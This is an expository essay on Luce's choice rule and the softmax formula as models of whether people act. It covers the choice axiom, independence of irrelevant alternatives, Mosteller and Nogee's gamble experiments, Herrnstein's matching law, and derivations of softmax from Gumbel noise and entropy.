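# Luce choice and softmax models of whether people act, and where they fail

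## Luce's choice rule and the softmax formula

Luce's choice rule gives the probability that a person picks one option out of several. It assigns each option a positive value v, and the probability of picking an option is its value divided by the sum of all the options' values. The American mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the rule in the late 1950s, most fully in a 1959 monograph. Softmax is the same rule written with exponentials. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and β, the sensitivity, sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. Economists call softmax the multinomial logit.

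The rule is widely used outside psychology. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on discrete-choice data assumes it, at least implicitly. Game theorists build it into models of imperfect play, and neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists fit it to their data under the name softmax.

The choice set is the set of options open to a person on one occasion, and doing nothing can be one of them. Someone who gets an email asking for a donation can give, pass the appeal on, or ignore it, and the rule treats all three the same way. Read this way, the rule is a general claim about action, the relative-utility account: whether a person acts depends only on the utility of acting compared with that of the alternatives, plus noise. This section covers the noise first, because without it a theory of choice would not need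 probabilities.

### Why a model of choice has to give probabilities

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, had 53 people make the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles in five separate sessions, and paid them according to the outcomes of the gambles they picked. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of research on preferences, report that people changed an average of 11 percent of their answers between the first session and the second, and still changed 9 percent between the fourth and the fifth. Individual rates ranged from 1 to 21 percent. Nobody repeated all 100 answers from the first session to the second, and only one person gave identical answers throughout the last three.

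Hey did not let people declare a tie, so some of this switching may come from people who did not care which of two gambles they got. That would also help explain why the rate is higher, about 25 percent, in several other experiments where the two gambles had roughly equal expected value (the average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability) and differed mainly in risk. Switching is about as common in surveys, where Jenke and King put the share of respondents who answer identical two-option questions differently at about 25 percent.

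Most of the inconsistency in people's repeated choices seems to come from inside the person, or at least not from the order of the questions. Researchers usually shuffle the questions between repetitions, and a gamble can look better or worse depending on what came just before it. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether this matters by repeating the questions sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a different one, with no feedback about outcomes. In their first experiment, with 155 people in the analysis and 47 pairs of gambles shown four times each, two answers to the same question matched 80.7 percent of the time. In the second, with 28 people and twelve repetitions over three days, they matched 76.0 percent of the time. Keeping the order the same made no difference in either experiment.

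If a person picks one of two gambles with probability p each time, independently, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A switching rate of 11 percent therefore corresponds to a p of about 0.94, and a rate of 25 percent to about 0.85. These rates are averages over questions. On some questions people will pick the same gamble almost every time, and on others they will pick each about equally often. In their first experiment, Spicer and colleagues found that answers were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value.

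Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had already found the same dependence in 1951, in an experiment closer to the question of whether a person acts. They offered people a gamble to accept or refuse and raised the prize step by step. Rieskamp and colleagues describe the result as a smooth S-shaped curve, with people accepting more often as the prize grew. If each person had a fixed threshold, they would have refused every time up to some prize and accepted every time above it. A usable model therefore has to give the probability of acceptance at each prize, and Luce's axiom is one of the simplest restrictions on such probabilities.

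### From the axiom to the ratio rule

Write p(a, A) for the probability that a person picks option a from the choice set A, and p(B, A) for the probability that the pick falls somewhere in a smaller group B within A. Luce's choice axiom, in the form that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, use, is that for every option a in B

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

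The probability of choosing a from the large set equals the probability that the choice is in B, times the probability of choosing a when only the options in B are available. This restricts how the choice probabilities in different sets relate to each other, and it can hold even if people don't choose in two steps.

The ratio rule follows in a few lines. Let A be any set containing a and b, and let B be just the pair {a, b}. Then the axiom gives

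p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A) and p(b, A) = p(b, B) × p(B, A).

Divide the one by the other, and p(B, A) drops out:

p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, B) / p(b, B).

The odds of a against b are the same in the large set as in the pair. Now take some option r as a yardstick, give it the value 1, and let v(a) be the odds of a against r. In a set that holds a, b and r, the odds of a against b are v(a)/v(b), and because odds do not change from set to set, they are v(a)/v(b) everywhere. Probabilities must also sum to one. Only one list of numbers has these ratios and this sum:

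p(a, A) = v(a) / Σ v(b), with the sum running over every b in A.

The ratio rule also implies the axiom, because multiplying v(a) over the total for B by the total for B over the total for A gives v(a) over the total for A. Only ratios of values matter, since a different yardstick would multiply all the values by the same constant and leave every probability unchanged. Deriving the ratio rule from the axiom also requires what Luce called positivity, the assumption that in a choice between any two options, each has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise some of the odds would be zero or infinite.

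If the email appeal has values of 2 for giving, 1 for forwarding it and 7 for ignoring it, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the email cannot be forwarded, the probabilities of giving and ignoring rise to 2/9 and 7/9, or about 0.22 and 0.78, but the odds of giving rather than ignoring stay at 2 to 7.

### Independence, regularity and transitivity

This constancy of odds is Luce's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is in the set. If adding the forward button had instead produced probabilities of 0.13 for giving, 0.10 for passing the email on and 0.77 for ignoring it, the odds of giving against ignoring would have fallen from 0.29 to 0.17. That would happen if most of the people who forwarded the email would otherwise have given. No single set of values can reproduce this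 plausible pattern.

Regularity, a weaker condition, holds when adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there. The made-up figures just given satisfy it, since giving fell from 0.22 to 0.13 and ignoring from 0.78 to 0.77. Regularity would have failed if the forward button had raised giving to 0.25. Luce's rule always satisfies regularity because the old options must keep their ratios to one another, so a new option that takes 10 percent of the choices has to take a tenth of each old option's share. Generalisations of the rule can violate regularity, as *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) stresses. In some, a person first screens out part of the set and then applies Luce's formula to the rest, so a new option that causes a rival to be screened out can raise the probability of choosing the remaining ones.

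Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition on choices between two options at a time. If people pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If A, B and C have Luce values of 6, 3 and 2, Luce's rule gives probabilities of 0.67 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C, so the condition holds. Luce's rule is much stricter than this condition, because it makes odds multiply along the chain. Odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C mean that the odds for A over C must be exactly 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, whereas strong stochastic transitivity allows any probability from 0.67 upwards.

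People's choices can violate even strong stochastic transitivity, which is a weaker condition than Luce's rule. Rieskamp and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment with three gambles of equal expected value: A was a 29 percent chance of $3, B a 5 percent chance of $17.50 and C a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People chose A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent of the time. Given those figures, strong stochastic transitivity requires that people choose A over C at least 72 percent of the time, and Luce's rule requires about 79 percent, but they did so only 51 percent of the time. B and C have such similar chances of winning that people probably compare them mostly by their prizes, which makes B seem much better than C.

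The name IIA causes confusion because psychologists often use it for a weaker condition, which concerns the order of choice probabilities rather than their ratio. Under the weaker condition, if people choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C, they must also choose A over D at least as often as they choose B over D. Suppose they choose A over C 70 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time, and A over D 40 percent of the time. Luce's rule then implies that they choose B over D exactly 30 percent of the time, while the weaker condition allows any rate up to 40 percent.

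Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that the order version is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues state that the order version neither implies regularity nor follows from it. Luce's constant-ratio IIA, however, does imply regularity, by the argument about the newcomer's share. Psychologists sensibly prefer the order version in experiments because a small shift in the strength of a preference is enough to break a constant ratio, while a reversal of order is harder to dismiss. But results consistent with the order version may tell us little about whether Luce's formula gives the right probabilities.

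Louis Thurstone's 1927 model is a rival to Luce's rule. In its simplest form, it gives each option a fixed worth plus normally distributed noise, and the person picks whichever option comes out higher at that moment. The model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but its odds don't multiply as they do under Luce's rule. If people choose A over B and B over C 84 percent of the time each, Thurstone's model predicts that they will choose A over C nearly 98 percent of the time, while Luce's rule predicts about 96.5 percent. Yellott (1977) reports in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce printed a table showing how closely the two models agree for pairs. Yellott also proved which noise distribution makes the agreement exact for larger sets.

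### Softmax, and what exponentiating changes

Written out in full, softmax is

p(a, A) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)), with the sum again over every b in A.

The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β(u(a) − u(b))), because the denominators cancel. The logarithm of the odds is therefore β times the difference in utility. If the only options are accepting and refusing, the probability of accepting is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the utility of accepting minus that of refusing. Plotted against d, this probability forms an S-shaped curve like the one Mosteller and Nogee found. When β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the curve steepens towards a step, where the person always takes the better option. When β is 1, an advantage of one unit of utility gives a probability of 0.73, and an advantage of about 2.8 units gives the 0.94 that corresponds to the average switching rate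 between Hey's first two sessions.

Softmax with a fixed β and fixed utilities is the same model as Luce's rule, with value measured on a different scale. If u = ln v and β = 1, then exp(βu) equals v, and softmax becomes Luce's ratio. Conversely, if v = exp(βu), any such softmax becomes a Luce rule that obeys the axiom in every choice set.

What does differ is the number that goes into the formula. An analyst who has measured utility somehow, in money or on a rating scale, can use it directly as the value in Luce's ratio or can exponentiate it first. The probabilities of choosing the better of two options then come apart:

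| Utilities of the two options | Utility itself as the value | Softmax with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 12 and 11 (10 added to both) | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 2 (both doubled) | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it moves the plain ratio's probabilities closer to 50%. Doubling both makes softmax favour the better option more strongly and has no effect on the plain ratio. Using utility itself as the value therefore requires a scale with a true zero, like those for weight and length. Softmax doesn't need a true zero, but it does need a meaningful unit, because the size of the unit determines what a given β means. Franke and Degen's tutorial *The softmax function* shows that multiplying all the utilities by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it. For example, utilities of 4 and 2 with a β of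 1 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 2 and 1 with a β of 2. Choice data alone can't separate β from the scale of the utilities, so saying that someone has a high β means little unless something other than their choices sets that scale.

The zero point of the utility scale matters especially when one option is doing nothing, because it's natural to give inaction a utility of 0 and measure the benefits and drawbacks of acting from there. The plain ratio then gives inaction a probability of zero, however small the benefit of acting. If the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits and its utility is −1, the ratio for acting is −1 divided by −1, which absurdly makes the person certain to act. Softmax avoids both problems because exp(0) is 1 and the exponential of a negative number is still positive.

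This doesn't show that people respond to differences rather than ratios. Someone who would nearly always take £2 over £1 might well choose £12 over £11 less consistently, and then the ratio of the amounts could describe the choices better. But that ratio rule is also a softmax, with the logarithm of money as its utility, so the two rules differ in how utility grows with the amount. Under both, the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the set (IIA). Franke and Degen wrongly write in a footnote that a linear or a power function of the scores lacks this independence. If each probability is a score, or a power of a score, divided by the total, the odds between two options still depend on those two scores alone, so IIA doesn't come from the exponential.

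Softmax is more general than Luce's rule only if β or the utilities can change with the set of options. Suppose two options have utilities 2 and 1, and β falls from 1 to 0.5 when a third option makes the decision harder. The odds of choosing the first over the second then fall from 2.7 to 1.6, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Such a model may be right, but it needs a rule for how β or the utilities change. If the utilities can change freely from set to set, the model can fit any nonzero choice probabilities, because with β = 1, setting each option's utility to the logarithm of its probability reproduces them exactly.

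The same goes for Luce's rule when the data come from a single choice set, and sometimes when they come from several. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm work out exactly which collections of choice sets can contradict it, starting from the multiplication of odds. In a cycle of options, such as a to b to c and back to a, each option has some probability of being chosen from a set that also contains the next one. Under Luce's rule, the product of these probabilities must equal the product for the same cycle in the opposite direction. They prove that data from any collection of sets fit the rule if and only if this equality holds for every cycle the sets allow, including cycles that pass through sets of three or more options. If the sets allow no cycle that runs through more than one of them, the data cannot contradict the rule.

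Their result means that a study of whether people act can fail to test Luce's rule. Imagine a charity that sends each person one of three appeals, which the person can answer or ignore. The data cover three pairs of options, each made up of one appeal and doing nothing. These pairs form no cycle, so any response rates are consistent with the rule. A rate of 20 percent gives an appeal a value of 0.25 relative to ignoring it, and a rate of 10 percent gives a value of 0.11. To test the rule, the charity has to let the appeals compete. If people receive both of these appeals and can answer only one, the rule predicts that 18 percent will answer the first and 8 percent the second. The charity could also ask people to pick one of the three appeals. If they picked the second more often than the first, although the first did better when each was sent alone, no values could fit both results.

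### Why Luce's axiom has been called a canon of rationality

Twenty years after proposing the axiom, Luce wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". He had in mind a principle of the economist Kenneth Arrow that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives but concerns choice without randomness. Economists know this form as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person would be willing to take certain options from a large set, and the set then shrinks but still contains at least one of them. The weak axiom requires that the person now be willing to take whichever of those options remain, and no others. For example, someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should not switch to steak because the pasta has run out.

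For decades, the link between Luce's axiom and the weak axiom was mostly a resemblance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues made it exact by dropping positivity, so that some options may have zero probability, and by reading "willing to take" as "takes with positive probability". To derive the weak axiom from Luce's, let B be part of A, and suppose that people sometimes pick something in B from A, so that p(B, A) > 0. For any a in B, Luce's axiom gives p(a, A) = p(a, B) p(B, A), so p(a, A) is positive exactly when p(a, B) is. The options that people sometimes take from B are therefore exactly those in B that they sometimes take from A, as the weak axiom requires.

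They also prove a converse, so Luce's axiom holds if and only if the options with positive probability obey the weak axiom and the probabilities among them keep their ratios as the set shrinks. This describes a person who first narrows the set to the options that are best by some consistent ranking, then breaks the tie at random with probabilities given by Luce's formula. A person offered two equally good £10 vouchers and a £5 one never takes the £5 voucher, and might take one of the £10 vouchers 60% of the time and the other 40% because the first shop is more familiar.

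This is a weaker defence of the rule than it sounds. People can become more consistent without choosing better. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people's answers became more consistent over the session, but they took the gamble with the higher expected value less often. A larger problem is that the versions of the rule that researchers fit to data nearly always include positivity, which gives every option some chance of being chosen from every set, even when another option in the set is plainly better. The weak axiom then holds trivially, because a person who might take anything from any set can't violate it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues themselves call the assumption that every option has a chance "unduly restrictive". The only substantive assumption left in an ordinary softmax model is therefore constant odds, which the weak axiom gives no reason to expect. The axiom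 restricts choices only in the limit, as β grows and the chance of taking anything but the best option shrinks towards zero.

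## Using the rule to predict whether a person acts

Constant odds don't restrict choices from a single set, so when the only question is whether someone responds to a message, the predictions have to come from the utilities the analyst assigns. In the simplest model, a person receives an input, such as a request, an offer or a warning, and either acts on it or does nothing.

### The two-option formula

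With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(βu_act) gives the S-shaped curve described earlier:

P(act) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_act − u_nothing))).

The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting, are simpler:

ln[P(act)/(1 − P(act))] = β(u_act − u_nothing).

Suppose someone asks a colleague to fill in a form. The benefit to the colleague is 3 and the effort subtracts 2, so acting has a utility of 1, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. The probability that the colleague fills in the form is 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.62 if β is 0.5. A shorter form, for which the effort subtracts only 1, would raise these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.73.

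When β is 1, an extra unit of utility from acting always adds 1 to the log-odds of acting, but its effect on the probability depends on where the person starts. Someone who is indifferent goes from 50 percent to 73 percent. If acting is 4 units worse than doing nothing, the probability rises from about 2 percent to 5 percent, and if it is 4 units better, from 98 percent to 99 percent. If the model is right, small incentives and small savings of effort mostly affect people who were already close to indifferent.

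### What response data cannot separate

Response rates depend only on the gap between the two utilities, so they can't be used to work out either utility alone. For this reason, when the statistics package Stata fits the economist Daniel McFadden's version of the multinomial logit, it estimates one fewer intercept than there are options. With two options, the single intercept describes the gap.

A response rate can change for several reasons. Suppose the colleague used to fill in such forms 73 percent of the time and now does so 62 percent of the time. If β is still 1, the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. The benefit may have fallen by half a unit, the effort may have risen by half a unit, or the colleague may have found something better to do. Alternatively, the gap may still be 1 and β may have halved. The cause matters to whoever sends the forms, because shortening the form is a good remedy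 for some of these changes and a poor one for others.

Varying something measurable helps. Suppose the sender pays for each form, and the colleague fills in 27 percent of them at £1 and 73 percent at £3. The log-odds are about −1 and +1, so if utility rises linearly with money, each pound adds 1 to the log-odds and the colleague is indifferent at £2. That figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the units of utility. But the data still don't show whether the £2 makes up for the effort of filling in the form or for the lost pleasure of whatever the colleague would otherwise be doing. They also don't separate β from the scale of utility, so they don't show how many units of utility a pound is worth.

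### Several ways to respond

Many inputs allow more than one response. The probability of acting is then the sum of the responses' values, divided by that sum plus the value of doing nothing. If doing nothing and each response have a value of 1, the probability of acting is 0.50 with one response, 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten.

Under softmax, n equally good responses have the same effect on the probability that a person acts as one response whose utility is higher by ln(n)/β. When β is 1, offering three responses instead of one therefore raises that probability as much as making the single response about 1.1 units better.

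The prediction depends on what the analyst counts as an option. A charity might replace one donation button with three, for £10, £20 and £50. If each has the same value as the original, the rule predicts that the response rate will rise from 50 to 75 percent. It would predict the same rise if all three buttons were for £10, unless the analyst counted them as one option. Not responding can also be counted as one option or several, because a person who ignores the appeal will do something else, such as reading the next email or making tea. If the analyst counts three ways of not responding, each with a value of 1, the rule predicts a response rate of only 25 percent for a single donation button.

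### Testable commitments

If utility is benefit minus effort cost, and β and the utilities stay fixed, the model has several consequences that experiments can check:

- The probability of acting follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the benefit rises, with no sudden step.
- The probability is never exactly zero or one. When β is 1, people accept an offer 10 units worse than doing nothing about once in 22,000 times.
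- Effort and benefit trade off at a fixed rate. One more unit of benefit makes up for one more unit of effort, whether the task is trivial or exhausting. Researchers have proposed other forms of effort cost that don't have this property.
- Adding a response always raises the probability of acting, however poor the new response is. This leaves no room for people who put off a decision because there are too many options.
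- Noticing the input has no separate role. Suppose people overlook 40 percent of messages and act on 73 percent of the rest. They then act on 44 percent overall, and an analyst using the model would infer that acting is slightly worse than doing nothing, with a gap of about −0.25.

Some failures would be more serious than others. If effort and benefit did not trade off at a fixed rate, changing the effort term could fix the model, and whether people act could still depend only on relative utility. But if utilities are fixed, the model cannot explain why adding another way to act would make people less likely to act. It also cannot explain a response rate that stays below 60 percent however large the benefit becomes, as would happen if 40 percent of people never saw the message.

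### Mosteller and Nogee's gambles

Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment is close to the two-option model because subjects could either take a gamble or turn it down. Moscati describes it in detail in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each received $1 at the start of every session. The experimenters showed them a poker-dice hand, a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07, and the odds of winning. A subject who accepted rolled five dice, won the prize if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if it didn't. Each subject faced such decisions many times.

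To measure the utility of money, Mosteller and Nogee had to find gambles that left a person indifferent. Indifference is hard to observe in someone who must say yes or no, so they borrowed a solution from Thurstone's work on perception and defined a person as indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time. Softmax also puts the utility gap at zero at this point.

They set the utility of no change in money at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. Take a hand that a player beats one time in six. If someone accepts this gamble half the time when the prize is M, its expected utility must equal that of refusing:

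(1/6) × u(M) + (5/6) × (−1) = 0, so u(M) = 5.

Doing this for seven hands gave them seven points on each person's utility curve.

Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten as the amounts grew, which implies an aversion to risk, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen. They then used the curves to predict whether the same people would accept more complicated gambles on two hands at once. They judged these predictions less good than they might have hoped, but wrote that "their general direction is correct".

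Rieskamp and colleagues note that the acceptance curves closely resemble those from experiments in which people judge loudness, heaviness or brightness. The curves are evidence against a fixed threshold, but much weaker evidence for softmax in particular, because Thurstone's model predicts almost the same shape. With suitable scaling, the two models' curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of choices at a single prize.

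The identification problem also arises in this experiment. The calculation above assumes that people value only the money in a gamble. Moscati points out that if they also enjoy gambling, the method overestimates the utility of the prizes. Suppose rolling the dice has a utility of 0.1 in itself, on the scale where losing 5 cents has a utility of −1. The true utility of the prize in the example is then 4.4 instead of 5, but the acceptance rates are the same. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, raised a similar objection about the odds. If people's sense of their chances differs from the stated probabilities, each point of indifference depends on two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the subjective probability of winning it.

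The setting was also about as favourable to the model as it could be. An experimenter put each gamble in front of the person and waited for an answer, so nobody could overlook an offer, and accepting took little effort. The results support a smooth curve for offers that people are already considering, but they are much weaker evidence about how people respond to an email they may never open.

### Herrnstein's matching law

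In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons with two keys to peck divided their pecks in proportion to the food they got from each. If the left key gives food 30 times an hour and the right key 10 times, the pigeon pecks the left key three times as often. This relation, called the matching law, has the same form as Luce's ratio, with the rate of reward as the value.

Herrnstein later extended the law to a single response, by assuming that an animal with only one key still has other things to do. Hill, Herbst and Sanabria (2012), in *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat*, set out the two assumptions behind the extension. The ratio of the response to all other behaviour matches the ratio of their rewards, and the two rates of behaviour add up to a constant k. Let B be the rate of the response, R the rate of reward for it and Re the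 rate of reward from everything else. Then B/(k − B) = R/Re, and solving for B gives

B = kR/(R + Re).

As R increases, the response rate rises steeply at first and then levels off towards k, reaching half of k when R equals Re. If a button gives 20 rewards an hour and everything else is worth 20 rewards an hour, a person presses at half the maximum rate. If everything else becomes worth 60, pressing falls to a quarter of the maximum, even though the button still gives 20.

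Herrnstein's formula applies the relative-utility account to rates of behaviour. It also avoids the problem a plain ratio has when doing nothing is worth zero. In the formula, doing nothing includes resting, grooming, daydreaming and whatever else the surroundings allow, so its value is unlikely ever to be zero.

The formula fits data from people well. *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect* (McDowell, 1982) reviews experiments in which Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan paid people to press a button. The first press after an unpredictable interval earned money, so pressing faster did little to raise earnings. Across 20 sets of data, the formula accounted for 89 to 99 percent of the variation in a person's response rate, averaging 96 percent. For nine sets of data from pigeons and rats, the average was 90 percent.

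These percentages are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem, because many curves that rise and level off would fit about as well. *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* explains the same shape differently. Responding faster takes more and more effort, so people stop speeding up once the extra reward is no longer worth the extra effort. On this explanation, the curve would level off even without competing rewards.

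A better test is to change the competing reward while keeping the reward for the response itself fixed. Bradshaw and colleagues did this by giving people two buttons. The first always paid 70 times an hour, and the second paid anywhere from 5 to 211 times an hour. As the second button paid more, people pressed the first one less, and the formula accounted for about 97 percent of the variation for the two people whose results McDowell shows. This is direct evidence that how much people do something depends on what else they could be doing, though some of the effect may occur simply because spending more time on one button leaves less time for the other.

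The evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In a 1974 study by Ayllon and Roberts, five fifth-grade boys earned points for correct answers on reading tests, and their disruptive behaviour in class fell. Nobody had told the teacher to respond to the disruption any differently, so it probably fell because the alternative, answering correctly, had become more rewarding. McDowell also reports the case of an 11-year-old boy whose family reprimanded him for scratching himself. With the reprimands treated as the reward, the formula accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in his scratching. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and there were only four periods of observation. More scratching could also have caused more reprimands, rather than the reverse.

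The meaning of the fitted numbers is less clear. Re is supposed to measure the other rewards in a person's surroundings. But when Szabadi, Bradshaw and Ruddle tested two people with histories of mania and depression, Re was lower than normal during mania and higher during depression, so it seems to depend partly on how much the person values the money. Hill and colleagues call the evidence for the usual interpretation of k and Re "somewhat mixed". McDowell adds that the formula may need changing when rewards are poor substitutes for each other. The formula predicts that any extra reward from elsewhere will reduce work, but free water can make an animal eat more and so work harder for food.

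Exact matching often fails too. Animals usually divide their responses more evenly than their rewards, and a common repair raises the ratio of rewards to a power s, which is typically around 0.8, and multiplies it by a bias b:

ln(B₁/B₂) = s × ln(R₁/R₂) + ln b.

Apart from the bias term, this is softmax with the logarithm of the reward rate as utility and s as the sensitivity. If one key gives a reward three times as often as the other and there is no bias, an animal with an s of 0.8 gives that key 71 percent of its responses, instead of the 75 percent expected under exact matching. People are less predictable than animals, matching in some experiments and departing widely from matching in others.

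### Why matching is not a law of single choices

McDowell (2013), in *On the theoretical and empirical status of the matching law*, describes the matching law as an account of continuous choice. It relates how often people or animals do something over a long period to how often that behavior has been rewarded. Deciding whether to answer a single donation email is different, because the recipient has no such history of rewards and a response rate over an hour is not the probability of responding on one occasion.

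An average rate can also hide the decisions that produce it. Hill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food and analysed their presses as bursts separated by pauses. A rat can reach a high average by pressing faster within each burst, continuing each burst for longer or pausing less between bursts. The hyperactive strain had shorter bursts than one comparison strain but started them more often. Starting a burst most resembles a decision to act, but Herrnstein's formula doesn't distinguish how often bursts start from how fast or long they are.

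The matching law can conflict with Luce's rule. In many experiments, the reward from an option depends on how much the animal uses it. If a third option draws behaviour away from the other two, their rewards may change by different proportions. Under matching, the ratio of responses to those two options then changes, but Luce's rule requires that ratio to stay constant. Prelec and Herrnstein, in *Feedback functions for reinforcement*, derive such a violation from the matching law and report that experiments approximately confirmed it.

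The case for matching as a sensible strategy also doesn't carry over to single choices. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports that people who match would get about 90 percent of the maximum possible gain after evaluating their options once. That is a good result for someone dividing a day's effort among tasks that become less rewarding the longer they go on. But suppose a person makes a single decision, where acting has a 70 percent chance of earning a reward and doing nothing has a 30 percent chance of earning the same reward. Acting with a probability of 0.7, in proportion to those chances, earns the reward 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for always acting.

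## Where the randomness comes from and whether one parameter can describe it

People who would gain from acting sometimes do nothing. Softmax describes all such lapses with one number, β, without explaining what causes them. Theorists have derived the formula from several causes, including momentary noise in how good each option seems, the mental effort of choosing precisely, and limited time to gather evidence. All of these can produce the same probabilities in a single choice set, so a good fit doesn't show which cause is responsible. But they imply that different things should change β, and experiments can test whether one value of β is enough.

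### Noise added to each utility

Suppose, as in Thurstone's model, that a person takes whichever option has the highest momentary utility, u(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is random noise. If the noise is independent across options and follows the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. Under this distribution, the noise is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

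The proof is short when β is 1. The person chooses a at a momentary utility of x if every other option is below x. Multiplying the density of a's momentary utility at x by the probability that all the others are lower, and integrating over x, gives

p(a, A) = ∫ exp(u(a) − x) exp(−S exp(−x)) dx, where S = Σ exp(u(b)) over every b in A.

The substitution z = exp(−x) turns this into exp(u(a)) times the integral of exp(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is exp(u(a))/S. For other values of β, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a high β means little noise.

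The psychologists Holman and Marley had found by 1965 that Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule. Yellott then showed that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel gives the rule once the data include choices among three options. For choices between two options, some other distributions also give it exactly. So data on whether people act or do nothing can't establish that the noise is Gumbel, even if softmax fits them perfectly.

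Yellott also gave a reason why the Gumbel might be special. If someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among these noise models, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln 10, and every drink gets the same shift. The highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw, so the person chooses their favourite more often. With normal noise and two drinks, someone who chooses the favourite 76 percent of the time from single servings would choose it about 89 percent of the time from ten of each.

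This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes independent noise for each identical cup. If someone's liking for coffee varies, it probably varies for all ten cups at once. The number of cups then makes no difference, whatever the distribution of the noise.

### Utility plus entropy

Softmax also follows if a person sets the choice probabilities themselves so as to maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) + H(p)/β, where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

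Softmax probabilities maximize average utility plus H/β, where H is the entropy of the probabilities. H is zero when the person always picks the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. As p(a) rises, this total changes at a rate of u(a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/β. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every option, because otherwise moving some probability from one option to another would increase the total. So ln p(a) equals βu(a) plus a constant, which is softmax. For options with utilities of 1 and 0 and a β of 1, the best probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. They give an average utility of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58, for a total of 1.31, compared with 1 for always taking the better option.

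Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain a preference for entropy as a saving in mental resources. A person starts with default probabilities p₀, and moving away from them uses resources. If the resources used in successive steps add up, and less probable events take more to bring about, the amount used must depend logarithmically on probability. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to p₀(a)exp(βu(a)), which is ordinary softmax when all the defaults are equal. When β is zero, the person follows the defaults. On this account, β should rise when thinking takes fewer resources. In rational inattention, a related theory, acquiring information uses the resources.

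The entropy term conflicts with expected utility theory, whose independence axiom requires the value of a lottery to be the weighted average of the values of its outcomes. If two options are each worth 1, picking between them at random should also be worth 1, but with a β of 1 the entropy term makes it worth 1.69. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying the axiom only to lotteries that the world imposes, because someone who is choosing could still choose differently. Pitis interprets the entropy term as the extra value of being able to choose.

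Pitis then derives both softmax and the entropy term from conditions on how an agent chooses and how it values a set of options:

- The ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their utilities.
- The agent is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one.
- Improving an option never lowers the value of the set.
- The probability of choosing an option depends only on how much value the set would lose without it.

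Let ψ(d) be the odds of one option against another when their utilities differ by d. Suppose the utilities of a and b differ by d₁, and those of b and c by d₂. The odds of a against c are the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives softmax. The condition about lost value then produces the entropy term. In the example above, removing the worse option lowers the set's value from 1.31 to 1, a loss of 0.31, and the probability of choosing that option is 1 − exp(−0.31) = 0.27.

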